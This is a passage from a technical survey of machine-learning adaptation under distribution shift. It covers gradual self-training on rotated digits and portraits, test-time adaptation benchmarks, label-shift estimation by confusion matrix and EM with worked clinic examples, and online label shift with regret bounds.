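Kumar and colleagues rotated handwritten digits (MNIST) by up to 60 degrees. The source images were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the target images by 55 to 60, and the intermediate images covered the range between. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model could not track an image from one angle to the next.

They also used Portraits, a collection of American high-school yearbook photographs labeled by gender. The source set had 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935, the intermediate set had the next 14,000, up to 1969, and the target set had 2,000 from 1969 to 1973.

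| Method | Rotating digits, accuracy (%) | Portraits, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images, pooled | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 83.8 |

Pooling gives the model the same intermediate images without their order, so most of the gain on digits comes from the order. The gain is much smaller on portraits. The source model was 98% accurate on photographs from its own period, so gradual self-training recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

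A separate comparison supported the theory about regularisation and hard labels. On digits, gradual self-training scored 83.8%, but only 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with soft labels. On portraits, it scored 82.6%, compared with 76.5% without regularisation and 80.1% with soft labels. More data did not make up for missing regularisation. With 20,000 digits, all rotated by another 3 degrees at each step, accuracy was 87.4% with regularisation and 55.1% without.

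### The number of steps and their size

If every step multiplies the error, a path with many intermediate domains should be a bad one, yet experiments had found a moderately large number helpful. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which errors add up instead:

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

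Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the source error, $\Delta$ is the average distance between successive domains, and $n$ is the number of examples in each domain. $O$ omits constants, and $\tilde O$ also omits logarithms. $T\Delta$ is the length of the path, $T/\sqrt n$ is the error from learning each step from a finite sample, and $1/\sqrt{nT}$ shrinks as the total amount of data grows. The distance averages over all the points that move, so a few outliers matter less than under the Wasserstein-infinity distance.

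For a given source and target, the path is shortest when the intermediate domains lie on the most direct route between them. Let $L$ be the length of that route and $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest average step one is willing to take. The best number of steps is then

$$T^* = \max\left\{\frac{L}{\Delta_{\max}},\ \tilde O\!\left(\Big(\frac{1}{1+\Delta_{\max}\sqrt n}\Big)^{2/3}\right)\right\}$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expression on the right never exceeds 1. By this formula, the best number of steps is therefore the smallest that stays within the step-size limit. For a total distance of 1.5 and a limit of 0.3 per step, that is five steps.

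The margin condition of Kumar and colleagues explains why the single jump fails. The new bound does not, because $T\Delta$ is 1.5 for the moving clusters whether they make one jump or five steps. The bound of Kumar and colleagues is also tighter for perfectly separated classes with unlimited data, where it stays at zero while the additive one grows with the length of the path.

Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off on rotated digits, digits with shifting pixel values, portraits and a table of forest data. As they increased the number of steps, the target error first fell and then rose, as the theory suggested.

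### When small steps fail

Suppose the clusters at −1 and +1 move towards each other, meet and swap places. The final data look the same as the initial data, so gradual self-training ends with every label wrong. Smaller steps do not help, because the clusters are indistinguishable when they meet. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the class centres to stay further apart than they can move in one step.

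Two classes can gradually take on each other's appearance while remaining distinguishable throughout the change. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, and vice versa. At 90 degrees the two digits still look different, so a model that sees the intermediate angles could in principle keep them apart.

The multiplicative bound fails when class proportions drift, because a model with low average error can still do poorly on a rare class that later becomes common. The additive bound measures distance over inputs and labels together, so this drift increases the path length but does not violate the bound's assumptions.

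The individual examples must also change gradually. Kumar and colleagues built another digit sequence by mixing nearly upright digits with digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees. The first intermediate domain had 5% turned digits, the next had 10%, and so on. The mixture changed only slightly at each step, but every digit that changed jumped by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy on this sequence, compared with 33.0% for self-training directly on the target.

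Finally, the data may change faster than the model can refit. If the clusters move 0.3 per batch and the model refits every three batches, they move 0.9 between refits and the labels stay correct. If it refits every four batches, they move 1.2 and the lower cluster crosses the threshold. Refitting more often leaves less data for each refit, and splitting a fixed amount of data into four times as many steps makes the $T/\sqrt n$ term eight times larger.

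Driving data shows a similar trade-off. *SHIFT* (2022) introduced a synthetic dataset in which weather and daylight change continuously within a sequence, and used it to test Tent. Faster changes required higher learning rates. In one test, the learning rate that adapted best to the target also caused the largest drop in performance on the original conditions.

A change that looks smooth to a person may make a model's performance drop abruptly. *Technical Report for ICCV 2023 Visual Continual Learning Challenge* (2023) tracked a frozen segmentation model's score on driving videos. The score fell gradually as rain or fog built up, but more abruptly as day turned to night.

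### Generating the missing domains

Often the order of the intermediate data is unknown, or the data are missing. When the order is unknown, the IDOL method from *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) arranges the data into a sequence of domains, from coarse groups to finer ones. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes two ways to generate missing data. One uses normalising flows, networks that transform one distribution into another through reversible steps. The other uses optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, and places new domains along that route.

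*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces separate steps with continuous movement. Its method, FlowGDA, takes a network's feature vectors $z_l$ from one domain and $z_r$ from the next, picks a point between them, $z_t = (1-t)z_l + t z_r$, and trains a second network to predict the displacement $z_r - z_l$ from that point. Another network learns to move source features towards the current domain. A loss on the source labels penalises movements that carry features out of their class.

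The table gives the target accuracies that Huang and colleagues report. GOAT generates domains by optimal transport, CNF uses normalising flows, and AST adds adversarial training to gradual self-training.

| Method | Rotated digits (%) | Colour-shifted digits (%) | Portraits (%) | Forest data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | 83.8 | 74.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 |
| GOAT | 86.4 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 69.9 |
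| CNF | 62.6 | – | 84.6 | – |
| AST | 90.6 | – | 84.8 | – |
| FlowGDA | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |

FlowGDA has the highest accuracy on all four datasets, but its lead over gradual self-training is probably smaller than reported. The self-training scores on rotated digits and portraits match those from Kumar and colleagues' comparison of regularisation and labels. Their main experiment gave higher scores, 87.9% on digits and 83.8% on portraits, which would reduce FlowGDA's lead from 13.2 to 9.1 points and from 5.0 to 3.8 points respectively. FlowGDA still works through the observed domains one pair at a time, so errors could accumulate.

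Generating intermediate domains does not always help. In this table, GOAT is less accurate than plain gradual self-training on the forest data, and CNF is much less accurate on rotated digits. A generated path is a guess about how the change happened. For digits turned upside down, the most direct path would match the source 9s with the rotated 6s because they look alike. The model would then learn the wrong labels, and only data observed at intermediate angles could correct this.

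### Gradual streams seen once

In the theory, the model can train thoroughly on each intermediate dataset, which online adaptation does not allow. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2022) brought generated domains to the online setting with a method called GTTA. GTTA keeps the labelled source data during deployment and uses them in one of two ways.

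The mixup version blends each source image with a test image that has similar predictions:

$$\tilde x = \tfrac{2}{3}\,x_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,x_{\text{test}}$$

The blend keeps the source image's true label. The style-transfer version redraws source images with the colours and textures of the test images. In both versions, the model trains on these correctly labelled images and, to close the remaining gap, on confident pseudo-labels for the test batch.

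To compare gradual with abrupt change, Marsden and colleagues raised each corruption from severity 1 to 5 and lowered it again before starting the next. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), which introduced RMT, uses the same schedule. The table shows errors at severity 5 only, so the corrupted images are equally difficult under both schedules. GTTA here refers to the mixup version with four updates per batch.

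| Method | CIFAR-10-C, abrupt → gradual (%) | CIFAR-100-C, abrupt → gradual (%) | ImageNet-C, abrupt → gradual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | 20.4 → 20.4 | 35.4 → 35.4 | 68.6 → 68.6 |
| Tent | 20.7 → 25.1 | 60.9 → 75.9 | 62.6 → 58.9 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 → 14.2 | 32.5 → 28.3 | 62.7 → 43.1 |
| GTTA | 15.6 → 13.0 | 28.9 → 26.1 | 57.1 → 47.7 |

CoTTA and GTTA do better when the corruption builds up gradually, while Tent does worse on two of the three benchmarks. But the gradual stream has nine blocks of images per corruption instead of one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of gradual change from the effect of a longer stream. CoTTA and GTTA may benefit partly from the extra data, and Marsden and colleagues attribute Tent's decline to the stream's length.

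Marsden and colleagues also built CarlaTTA, a set of simulated driving sequences in which light and weather change continuously. The combined sequence contains several cycles of day, night, fog and rain. The highway sequence adds a drive out of the city, which also changes the class proportions. Scores are mean intersection over union.

| Method | Day to night (%) | Combined (%) | Highway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
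| Frozen source model | 58.4 | 46.6 | 28.7 |
| Recomputed statistics | 62.0 | 52.6 | 32.8 |
| Running average of statistics | 63.4 | 53.9 | 31.9 |
| Tent | 61.5 | 50.3 | 32.0 |
| CoTTA | 61.4 | 46.4 | 33.8 |
| Self-training alone | 63.2 | 50.3 | 33.2 |
| Style transfer alone | 66.0 | 59.1 | 41.9 |
| GTTA, with style transfer | 66.7 | 60.3 | 44.8 |

The running average is the simplest method that relies on the stream changing gradually. After each image, it keeps 90% of the old normalisation statistics and takes 10% from the new image. It beats fresh statistics on the day-to-night and combined sequences but does worse on the highway sequence.

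CoTTA ends slightly below the frozen model on the combined sequence, which Marsden and colleagues attribute to a teacher that lags behind the current conditions. Under the averaging rule, a teacher with $\alpha = 0.999$ would trail the student by 999 updates if the student's weights moved at a constant rate.

Most of GTTA's advantage comes from training on restyled source images with true labels. Adding self-training raises the score on the combined sequence by only 1.2 points and lowers the score on a separate fog sequence from 62.2% to 61.6%. This is good evidence for keeping labelled source data available, but much weaker evidence that online self-training alone can follow a gradual change.

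### BECoTTA's blended weather

*BECoTTA* (Lee, Yoon and Hwang, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Continual Gradual Shifts. It uses the fog, night, rain and snow photographs from ACDC and gradually changes the probability of drawing each kind. In the transition from fog to night, for example, foggy photographs become rarer and night photographs more common, so a batch near the transition contains both.

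BECoTTA adds small trainable modules, called experts, to a frozen network. For each image, a router selects a few experts, and the method updates only those, by minimising the entropy of confident predictions. Similar conditions such as fog and snow can share experts, while night images mostly use others.

The frozen model averaged 53.1% over the benchmark's four tasks, Tent averaged 53.6%, and EcoTTA, which also adds small modules, averaged 57.0%. The largest version of BECoTTA scored 57.1% without preparation and 60.2% when Lee and colleagues first prepared it on source images altered to look darker, brighter or blurred. Nearly all of its lead over EcoTTA therefore comes from this preparation and the additional routers that go with it.

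The benchmark gradually changes the proportion of photographs taken in each condition, but not the photographs themselves. No photograph shows a scene halfway between fog and night, just as no digit in Kumar and colleagues' mixed sequence was halfway through its rotation. The theory gives no reason to expect self-training to benefit from this kind of transition. The benchmark tests whether a method can handle each image in a mixed batch appropriately, whereas CCC changes the corruption of the images in small steps.

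Maharana and colleagues add that both benchmarks still resemble the fixed-block sequences, with long-lasting domains in a predictable order, and that batches mixing domains make up only a small fraction of the data.

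## Label shift: estimating and correcting changed class proportions

Under label shift, only the class proportions change, so the network's learned features still apply. The usual method therefore leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs. In the simplest case, the proportions change once, as when a diagnostic model moves to a clinic with far more sick patients.

Suppose a model estimates each patient's probability of illness from a scan, and the patient tests positive if that probability is above a threshold. In the clinic that supplied the training data, 10% of patients were ill. The model gives a positive result for 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 80% of healthy ones (its specificity), so 27% of patients there tested positive. In a new clinic, 55% of patients test positive.

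### The correction formula

With $s$ for the old clinic and $t$ for the new one, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_s(x\mid y)=\frac{p_s(y\mid x)\,p_s(x)}{p_s(y)},\qquad p_t(x\mid y)=\frac{p_t(y\mid x)\,p_t(x)}{p_t(y)}$$

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Equating the right-hand sides and solving for the new probability gives

$$p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{p_s(x)}{p_t(x)}\cdot\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\;p_s(y\mid x)$$

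The first factor is the same for every class, so it cancels once the probabilities have to add up to one:

$$p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{w_y\,p_s(y\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_s(j\mid x)},\qquad w_y=\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}$$

If half the patients in the new clinic are ill, the ratio $w$ is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for illness and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for health. For a patient to whom the model first gave a 30% probability of illness, the weighted values are 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for illness and 0.56 × 0.7 ≈ 0.39 for health. These sum to 1.89, so the corrected probability of illness is 1.5/1.89, or 79%.

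With two classes, the correction multiplies every patient's odds of illness by the same number, here 9. This keeps the ranking of patients the same but changes how many pass a given threshold. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, an error in the log-odds keeps its size, but the error in probability may grow. For example, if the model gives a patient a 2% probability of illness when 1% would be right, the corrected probability is 16% when 8% would be right.

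### Estimating the proportions from a confusion matrix

The formula needs the new proportions, and the new clinic has no labels. The 55% of patients who test positive include false alarms, so the share of ill patients $\pi$ has to satisfy

$$0.55 = 0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi)$$

which gives $\pi = 0.5$. With more classes, the single equation becomes a linear system. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability that the model predicts class $i$ for a member of class $j$, measured on labelled source data that the model did not train on, and let $q_i$ be the share of the new data for which it predicts class $i$. Then $q = C\,p_t$, and the new proportions are $C^{-1}q$.

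*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) analysed this method for modern classifiers. Epidemiologists had used the same idea in 1966. Besides label shift itself, the method requires that every class in the new data occur in the source data and that the matrix be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible when the model flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. The model may otherwise be inaccurate, biased or overconfident.

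A weak model still makes the estimate unstable. In the clinic, solving for $\pi$ means dividing by 0.7, the difference between the two flagging rates. With 1,000 patients, chance alone moves the share of positives by about 1.6 percentage points, which moves the estimate by 2.2. If the model flagged 30% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.1, and an error of 1.6 points would become 16. Small errors in the matrix grow in the same way, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error in the ratios shows the same dependence:

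$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{C_0}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled source examples, $m$ the number of unlabelled new ones, $k$ the number of classes and $C_0$ a constant. The quantity $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint frequencies of predicted and true classes. It is zero if the model cannot tell some classes apart. Even for a perfect classifier, it is only as large as the rarest class's share of the source data, so Lipton and colleagues recommend training sets with equal numbers of examples from each class.

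The equation can also give impossible answers. If only 15% of patients tested positive, it would put the share of ill patients at −7%. Lipton and colleagues set negative ratios to zero. They also describe a "soft" version that averages the model's probabilities instead of counting its predicted labels, which helps when the model never ranks a rare class first.

*Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) applies Bayesian inference to the same linear system, which gives a range of plausible class proportions instead of a single estimate.

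### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the proportions by using the correction formula repeatedly. Their procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general way to fit a model when part of the data is missing, here the labels. It starts from the source proportions and alternates two steps:

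1. Correct every patient's probabilities with the current estimate of the proportions.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.

$$p^{(r+1)}(y)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p^{(r)}(y\mid x_k)$$

Here $r$ is the round number and $N$ is the number of patients. The calculation can be done by hand if each scan is replaced by its test result. In the old clinic, a third of the patients who tested positive and 1.4% of those who tested negative were ill. The first average in the new clinic is 0.55 × 33.3% + 0.45 × 1.4% = 19%. This is higher than the old clinic's 10%, so the next correction raises every patient's probability of being ill, and the average rises to 29%. Later rounds give 38%, 44% and 47%, and the estimate converges to 50%, the same value that the confusion matrix gave.

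The method of Saerens and colleagues works only if the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate and the new dataset is large enough, though in their tests a sample of 100 cases did about as well as one of 1,000. They also tried the method on three medical datasets, training on equal numbers of each class and testing on data where the rarer class made up 20%.

| Dataset | Share inferred by EM (%) | Share inferred by confusion matrix (%) | Accuracy, uncorrected (%) | Accuracy, corrected with EM (%) | Accuracy, corrected with true shares (%) |
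|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8 | 31.3 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 18.0 | 26.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 24.6 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

EM came closer to the true share on two of the three, but the comparison is probably unfair to the confusion matrix. Saerens and colleagues computed the matrix on the training data, where a network makes fewer mistakes than it does on new patients. A matrix that understates the errors pulls the estimate towards the training set's proportions. This happened on artificial data, where the matrix method estimated a true share of 10% as 18% and one of 90% as 81%. The two methods still led to similar accuracy after correction.

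### Calibrated maximum likelihood

EM looks for the proportions that make the new data most probable. In terms of the ratios, it maximises

$$\sum_{k}\log\sum_y w_y\,p_s(y\mid x_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y w_y\,p_s(y)=1,\; w_y\ge 0$$

Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that the objective is concave, so any local maximum is also global.

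More seriously, the objective treats the model's probabilities as correct, but neural networks tend to be overconfident. Suppose the model gives every positive patient a 50% probability of being ill instead of the correct 33%. EM then estimates that 57% of patients in the new clinic are ill, instead of 50%. In the old clinic, where nothing has changed, it estimates 22% instead of 10%. The confusion matrix gives the right answer in both clinics because it uses only which patients test positive.

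Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate the model before running EM. Temperature scaling, a standard method, divides all the raw class scores by one number, chosen on labelled source data. They found that this left some classes systematically overrated and others underrated, so they also added a constant to each class's score, which they call bias correction. In the ratio EM uses to reweight each class, they divide by the model's average predicted probability for that class in the source data, not the class's true frequency. For the overconfident model above, that average is 14.5%. In the old clinic, EM then settles at 14.5%, so the ratio is 1 and the outputs don't change.

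*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the method converges on the right answer if the soft confusion matrix is invertible and the model is fully calibrated. A model is fully calibrated if, among all inputs with the same predicted probabilities, the classes occur in exactly those proportions. The paper's error bound has one term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of unlabelled examples, and another proportional to the calibration error, which more unlabelled data cannot reduce.

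Garg and colleagues also explain why calibrated maximum likelihood does better than the confusion matrix. Counting predicted labels treats patients rated at 51% and 99% alike, which discards information. When they restricted maximum likelihood to the information in the confusion matrix, its advantage disappeared. With all the information, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The two methods agreed in the hand calculation above because both used only a positive or negative result.

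### How the errors compare

The table shows the median squared error, in thousandths, of the ratios estimated in Alexandari and colleagues' experiments. They changed the class proportions drastically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and raised the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90% in photographs of the retina. The table uses the soft version of the confusion matrix.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retina photographs |
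|---|---|---|---|
| EM, uncalibrated | 7.95 | 1,716 | 56.7 |
| Confusion matrix, uncalibrated | 0.92 | 443 | 25.6 |
| EM, bias-corrected calibration | 0.22 | 116 | 10.4 |
| Confusion matrix, bias-corrected calibration | 1.04 | 304 | 14.2 |

Calibration moves EM from last place to first, but the ranking varies with the setting. When the share of healthy eyes fell to 50% instead, EM did best even without calibration. Under mild shift on CIFAR-100, a regularised confusion-matrix method narrowly beat calibrated EM at the largest sample size.

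*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents LEIP, a newer estimator that counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities. LEIP first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the rest from most to least confident, correcting each one using the proportions counted so far and adding its label to the count. Under extreme shift on CIFAR-10, with bias-corrected calibration on 2,500 images, the error was 2.07 thousandths for LEIP, 3.16 for EM and 4.66 for the regularised confusion matrix. Without calibration, the confusion matrix did best, with errors of 12.62 for LEIP, 14.06 for EM and 5.27 for the confusion matrix. The abstract's claim that LEIP consistently beats maximum likelihood is too strong, because EM did slightly better on handwritten digits in several of the tests without bias correction.

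Better estimates do not always produce a much better classifier. On CIFAR-10, Alexandari and colleagues gained 5.8 percentage points of accuracy under extreme shift, 2.1 under moderate shift and 0.8 under mild shift. Zhang and colleagues saw a slight gain under extreme shift and no significant change otherwise. They also found that correction noticeably lowered average recall (the share of each class's examples classified correctly, averaged over classes) under extreme shift.

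If only 1% of the clinic's patients were ill, the correction would lower a predicted 60% probability of illness to 12%. The model would then miss more of the ill patients but raise fewer false alarms. The corrected probabilities would still be right, and choosing the most probable class would minimise the total number of errors. But a clinic that cares more about missed illness than about false alarms should use a lower threshold for diagnosing illness.

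### Why the features should stay as they are

Correcting the outputs leaves the network's weights and normalisation statistics unchanged, so wrong predictions can't damage it. Setting every ratio to 1 restores the source model exactly. Correction requires labelled source data only before deployment, to measure a confusion matrix or fit the calibration.

When the classes look the same as before, altering the features can do harm. Recomputed batch-normalisation statistics, for example, shift when only the class proportions change. If a feature averages 2 among ill patients and 0 among healthy ones, its overall mean is 0.2 in the old clinic and 1.0 in the new one. Recomputing would lower every patient's value by 0.8 before rescaling, so the next layer would receive values for ill patients that are closer to those it used to receive for healthy ones.

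Training the network to make the two clinics' features look alike has a similar problem. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* proves a trade-off between matching the features and keeping the error low in both domains when class proportions differ. If the features had the same distribution in both clinics, a classifier would label the same share of patients ill in each. The true shares are 10% and 50%, so its error rates in the two clinics would add up to at least 40 percentage points.

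Correcting for label shift can lower accuracy when the class proportions have not changed, because the estimated proportions contain noise. In one such test by Saerens et al., correction reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens et al. and Lipton et al. both suggest testing whether the proportions have changed before correcting.

### When the images change too

Suppose the new clinic also has an old scanner, whose poorer images cut the model's sensitivity to 60%. Half the patients are ill, so the model labels 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% of patients positive. The method still uses a sensitivity of 90% and estimates that $(0.4-0.2)/0.7$, or 29%, are ill. It therefore multiplies each patient's odds of illness by 3.6 instead of 9, and a patient whose predicted probability of illness was 30% is moved to 61% instead of 79%.

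This correction at least goes in the right direction. It can go in the wrong direction when the images change but the class proportions do not. In a clinic where the share of ill patients stays at 10% but poor images double the false-alarm rate to 40%, the test is positive for 45% of patients. The method infers that 36% are ill and raises the patient's predicted probability of illness from 30% to 68%, which adds to the false alarms that the scanner caused. Even using the true proportions would not restore the information lost from the images, so any remedy for that loss has to act on the images or the features.

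*RLSbench* (2023) tests adaptation methods on "relaxed" label shift, where the classes change in appearance as well as proportion. Popular domain adaptation methods often beat the source model when the proportions stayed the same, but did worse than it when the proportions changed severely. Two additions made several methods, including one based on batch normalisation, significantly better than the source model. One resamples the data during adaptation to balance the source classes and the target pseudo-labels. The other corrects the final outputs with an estimate of the target proportions. Adaptation can therefore correct both features and outputs, as long as the change in proportions does not distort the features.

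### Weaker assumptions

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) moves the assumption from the raw input to a representation $Z=g(X)$, such as the features of a network. Generalised label shift requires

$$p_s(Z\mid Y=y)=p_t(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every class } y$$

A new scanner might darken every image, which violates the ordinary label shift assumption, but leave features that measure contrast within the lung unchanged. It is not enough for the features' distribution within each class to stay the same, because a representation that gives every image the same value also meets this condition but cannot distinguish the classes.

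The clinic's estimate requires even weaker assumptions. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) show in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* that only the score used in the calculation must keep its distribution within each class. The estimated share of ill patients is correct if sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% and 80%, even if the images change. Correcting an individual rating of 30% also requires scores near 30% to remain as common within each class as before.

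Other proposals allow the appearance of a class to change in a restricted way. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* assumes that each class consists of unknown subclasses and that only their proportions change. For example, the test might detect 95% of advanced cases and 45% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 90% if nine in ten ill patients have advanced disease, and 60% if three in ten do. A changed mix of cases could have the same effect as the old scanner, even if neither stage looks any different.

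*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) introduces sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features can change together. The new clinic's patients might be both older and sicker, while the distribution of scans for any given age and state of health stays the same. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) examines how this assumption relates to covariate shift.

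Factorizable joint shift covers a change in class proportions followed by covariate shift, or the reverse order. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends the EM procedure to this kind of shift and to labels that need not be classes. Factorizable joint shift is more general than label shift, however, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) shows that unlabelled data do not fully determine it without further assumptions.

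### Testing the assumption

Two tests with similar names assume label shift and check only whether the class proportions have changed. Saerens and colleagues compare the likelihood of the new data under the old and the estimated proportions, and Lipton and colleagues compare the distribution of the model's predictions on the old and new data. In the clinic with the old scanner, either test would detect that positives had risen from 27% to 40%, but not that the scanner was partly responsible.

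Vaz and colleagues test a consequence of the assumption itself. If the scores keep their distribution within each class, the new scores must be a mixture of the old scores of ill patients and the old scores of healthy ones. The test finds the mixture that fits best and measures the remaining gap:

$$T=\min_{0\le\pi\le1} d\big(\pi F_{\text{ill}}+(1-\pi)F_{\text{healthy}},\;F_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Each $F$ is a cumulative distribution of scores, and $d$ measures the distance between two of them. Simulating data that satisfy the assumption shows how large a gap chance alone would produce.

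The test needs continuous scores. With only positive and negative results, some mixture of the two groups exactly matches any share of positives from 20% to 90%, so the test would find nothing wrong at 40%. The full scores might reveal the scanner's effect, for instance if many ill patients now had middling scores that used to be rare in both groups.

The test can still miss some failures. If healthy patients' scores became identical to those of ill patients, the new data would fit a mixture with 100% ill. In simulations by Vaz and colleagues, the test usually detected violations but lost its power in this situation. Lipton and colleagues outline a similar check for many classes, which reweights the source examples by the estimated ratios and compares their features with those of the new data. A gap much larger than sampling error is evidence against the label shift assumption, but a small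 gap doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

A few labels can also reveal a wrong estimate. If a laboratory checked 50 randomly chosen patients in the clinic with the old scanner, it would find about 25 ill. An estimate of 29% predicts about 14, a difference of more than three standard deviations. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) develops a sequential check for labelled outcomes that arrive one at a time. "Anytime-valid" means the clinic can look at the evidence after every result without raising the risk of a false conclusion. The check tests a correction that someone has already proposed, perhaps from a regulator's figures. It can confirm that the correction fits the incoming outcomes, but it does not estimate the size of the shift. The paper still recommends methods such as the confusion matrix for that.

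## Class proportions that keep changing

In the last section, the clinic's share of ill patients changed once. In reality it may rise through the autumn, jump with an outbreak and fall again in spring. An estimate based on all the data so far is then out of date, while one based on today's few patients is mostly noise.

Researchers call this setting online label shift. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a model that distinguishes flu from hay fever. Each disease's symptoms stay the same, but its frequency depends on the season. Unlabelled samples arrive in rounds of one or a few. The class proportions $p_t(y)$ may change from one round $t$ to the next, while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same as in the source data. In each round, the model makes its predictions, then updates without feedback before the next round.

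### Estimating the error without labels

Online learning, an older field, offers algorithms that update a model after each round using the loss it has just incurred. Here nobody observes the loss, but Wu and colleagues show how to estimate it. A classifier's expected error in round $t$ is its error on each class, weighted by the current proportions:

$$\ell_t(f) = \sum_y p_t(y)\,e_y(f)$$

Under label shift, the error $e_y(f)$ on each class $y$ stays the same over time, so one can measure it on labelled source data. The only remaining unknown is the class proportions $p_t(y)$ at time $t$, which one can estimate by inverting the confusion matrix, even from a single sample.

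The clinic's model flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. One positive result gives an estimated share of ill patients of $(1-0.2)/0.7$, or 114%, and one negative result gives −29%. Both values are impossible, but the estimates are correct on average. If half the patients are ill, 55% test positive, and the estimates average 50%. The corresponding estimates of the model's error rate are 8.6% after a positive result and 22.9% after a negative one, and they average 15%, the true rate.

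This estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, only if the classifier under evaluation does not depend on the current samples and the confusion matrix is exact. Bai, Zhang and colleagues show in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* that measuring the matrix on $N$ source examples leaves a bias of order $1/\sqrt N$.

### Static and dynamic regret

Regret is the loss a method incurs beyond that of some benchmark. Over $T$ rounds, the two main versions are

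$$\text{static}=\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(f_t)-\min_f\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(f),\qquad \text{dynamic}=\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(f_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T\min_f \ell_t(f)$$

Static regret compares a method with the best single classifier for the whole stream. Dynamic regret compares it with the best classifier for each round, so only dynamic regret measures how well the method tracks changing class proportions. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients are ill for half the year and 50% for the other half. The best fixed correction assumes 30% all year, which is wrong every day. A method that used this correction would have no static regret, but its dynamic regret would grow daily.

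No method can keep dynamic regret low on every stream, because proportions that jump unpredictably in every round leave nothing to learn from the past. The bounds therefore depend on the total variation in the proportions:

$$V_T=\sum_{t=2}^T\sum_y |p_t(y)-p_{t-1}(y)|$$

If the share of people who are ill rises from 10% to 50%, the healthy share falls by the same 0.4, so the change contributes 0.8 whether it takes a day or a year.

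### Follow-the-history and gradient descent

Wu and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its outputs with a vector of assumed proportions, $r_t$. Their simplest method, follow-the-history, averages every estimate so far:

$$r_{t+1}=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t \hat p_i$$

After 900 days at 10% ill and 100 days at 50%, it would assume about 14%. The second method, online gradient descent, moves $r_t$ a small step in the direction that lowers the estimated loss, then replaces the result with the nearest valid set of proportions. A measured error rate changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. One version therefore uses a smooth substitute, one minus the probability the model gives the true class.

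Both methods have guarantees on static regret. Gradient descent's guarantee requires the loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that downhill steps lead to the lowest point. Wu and colleagues found their loss approximately convex in experiments, but Bai and colleagues object that it can hardly be convex, because the corrected classifier picks the most probable class. Follow-the-history's guarantee does not require convexity, but it assumes that correcting with the true class proportions works best, which is roughly true for an accurate, well-calibrated model.

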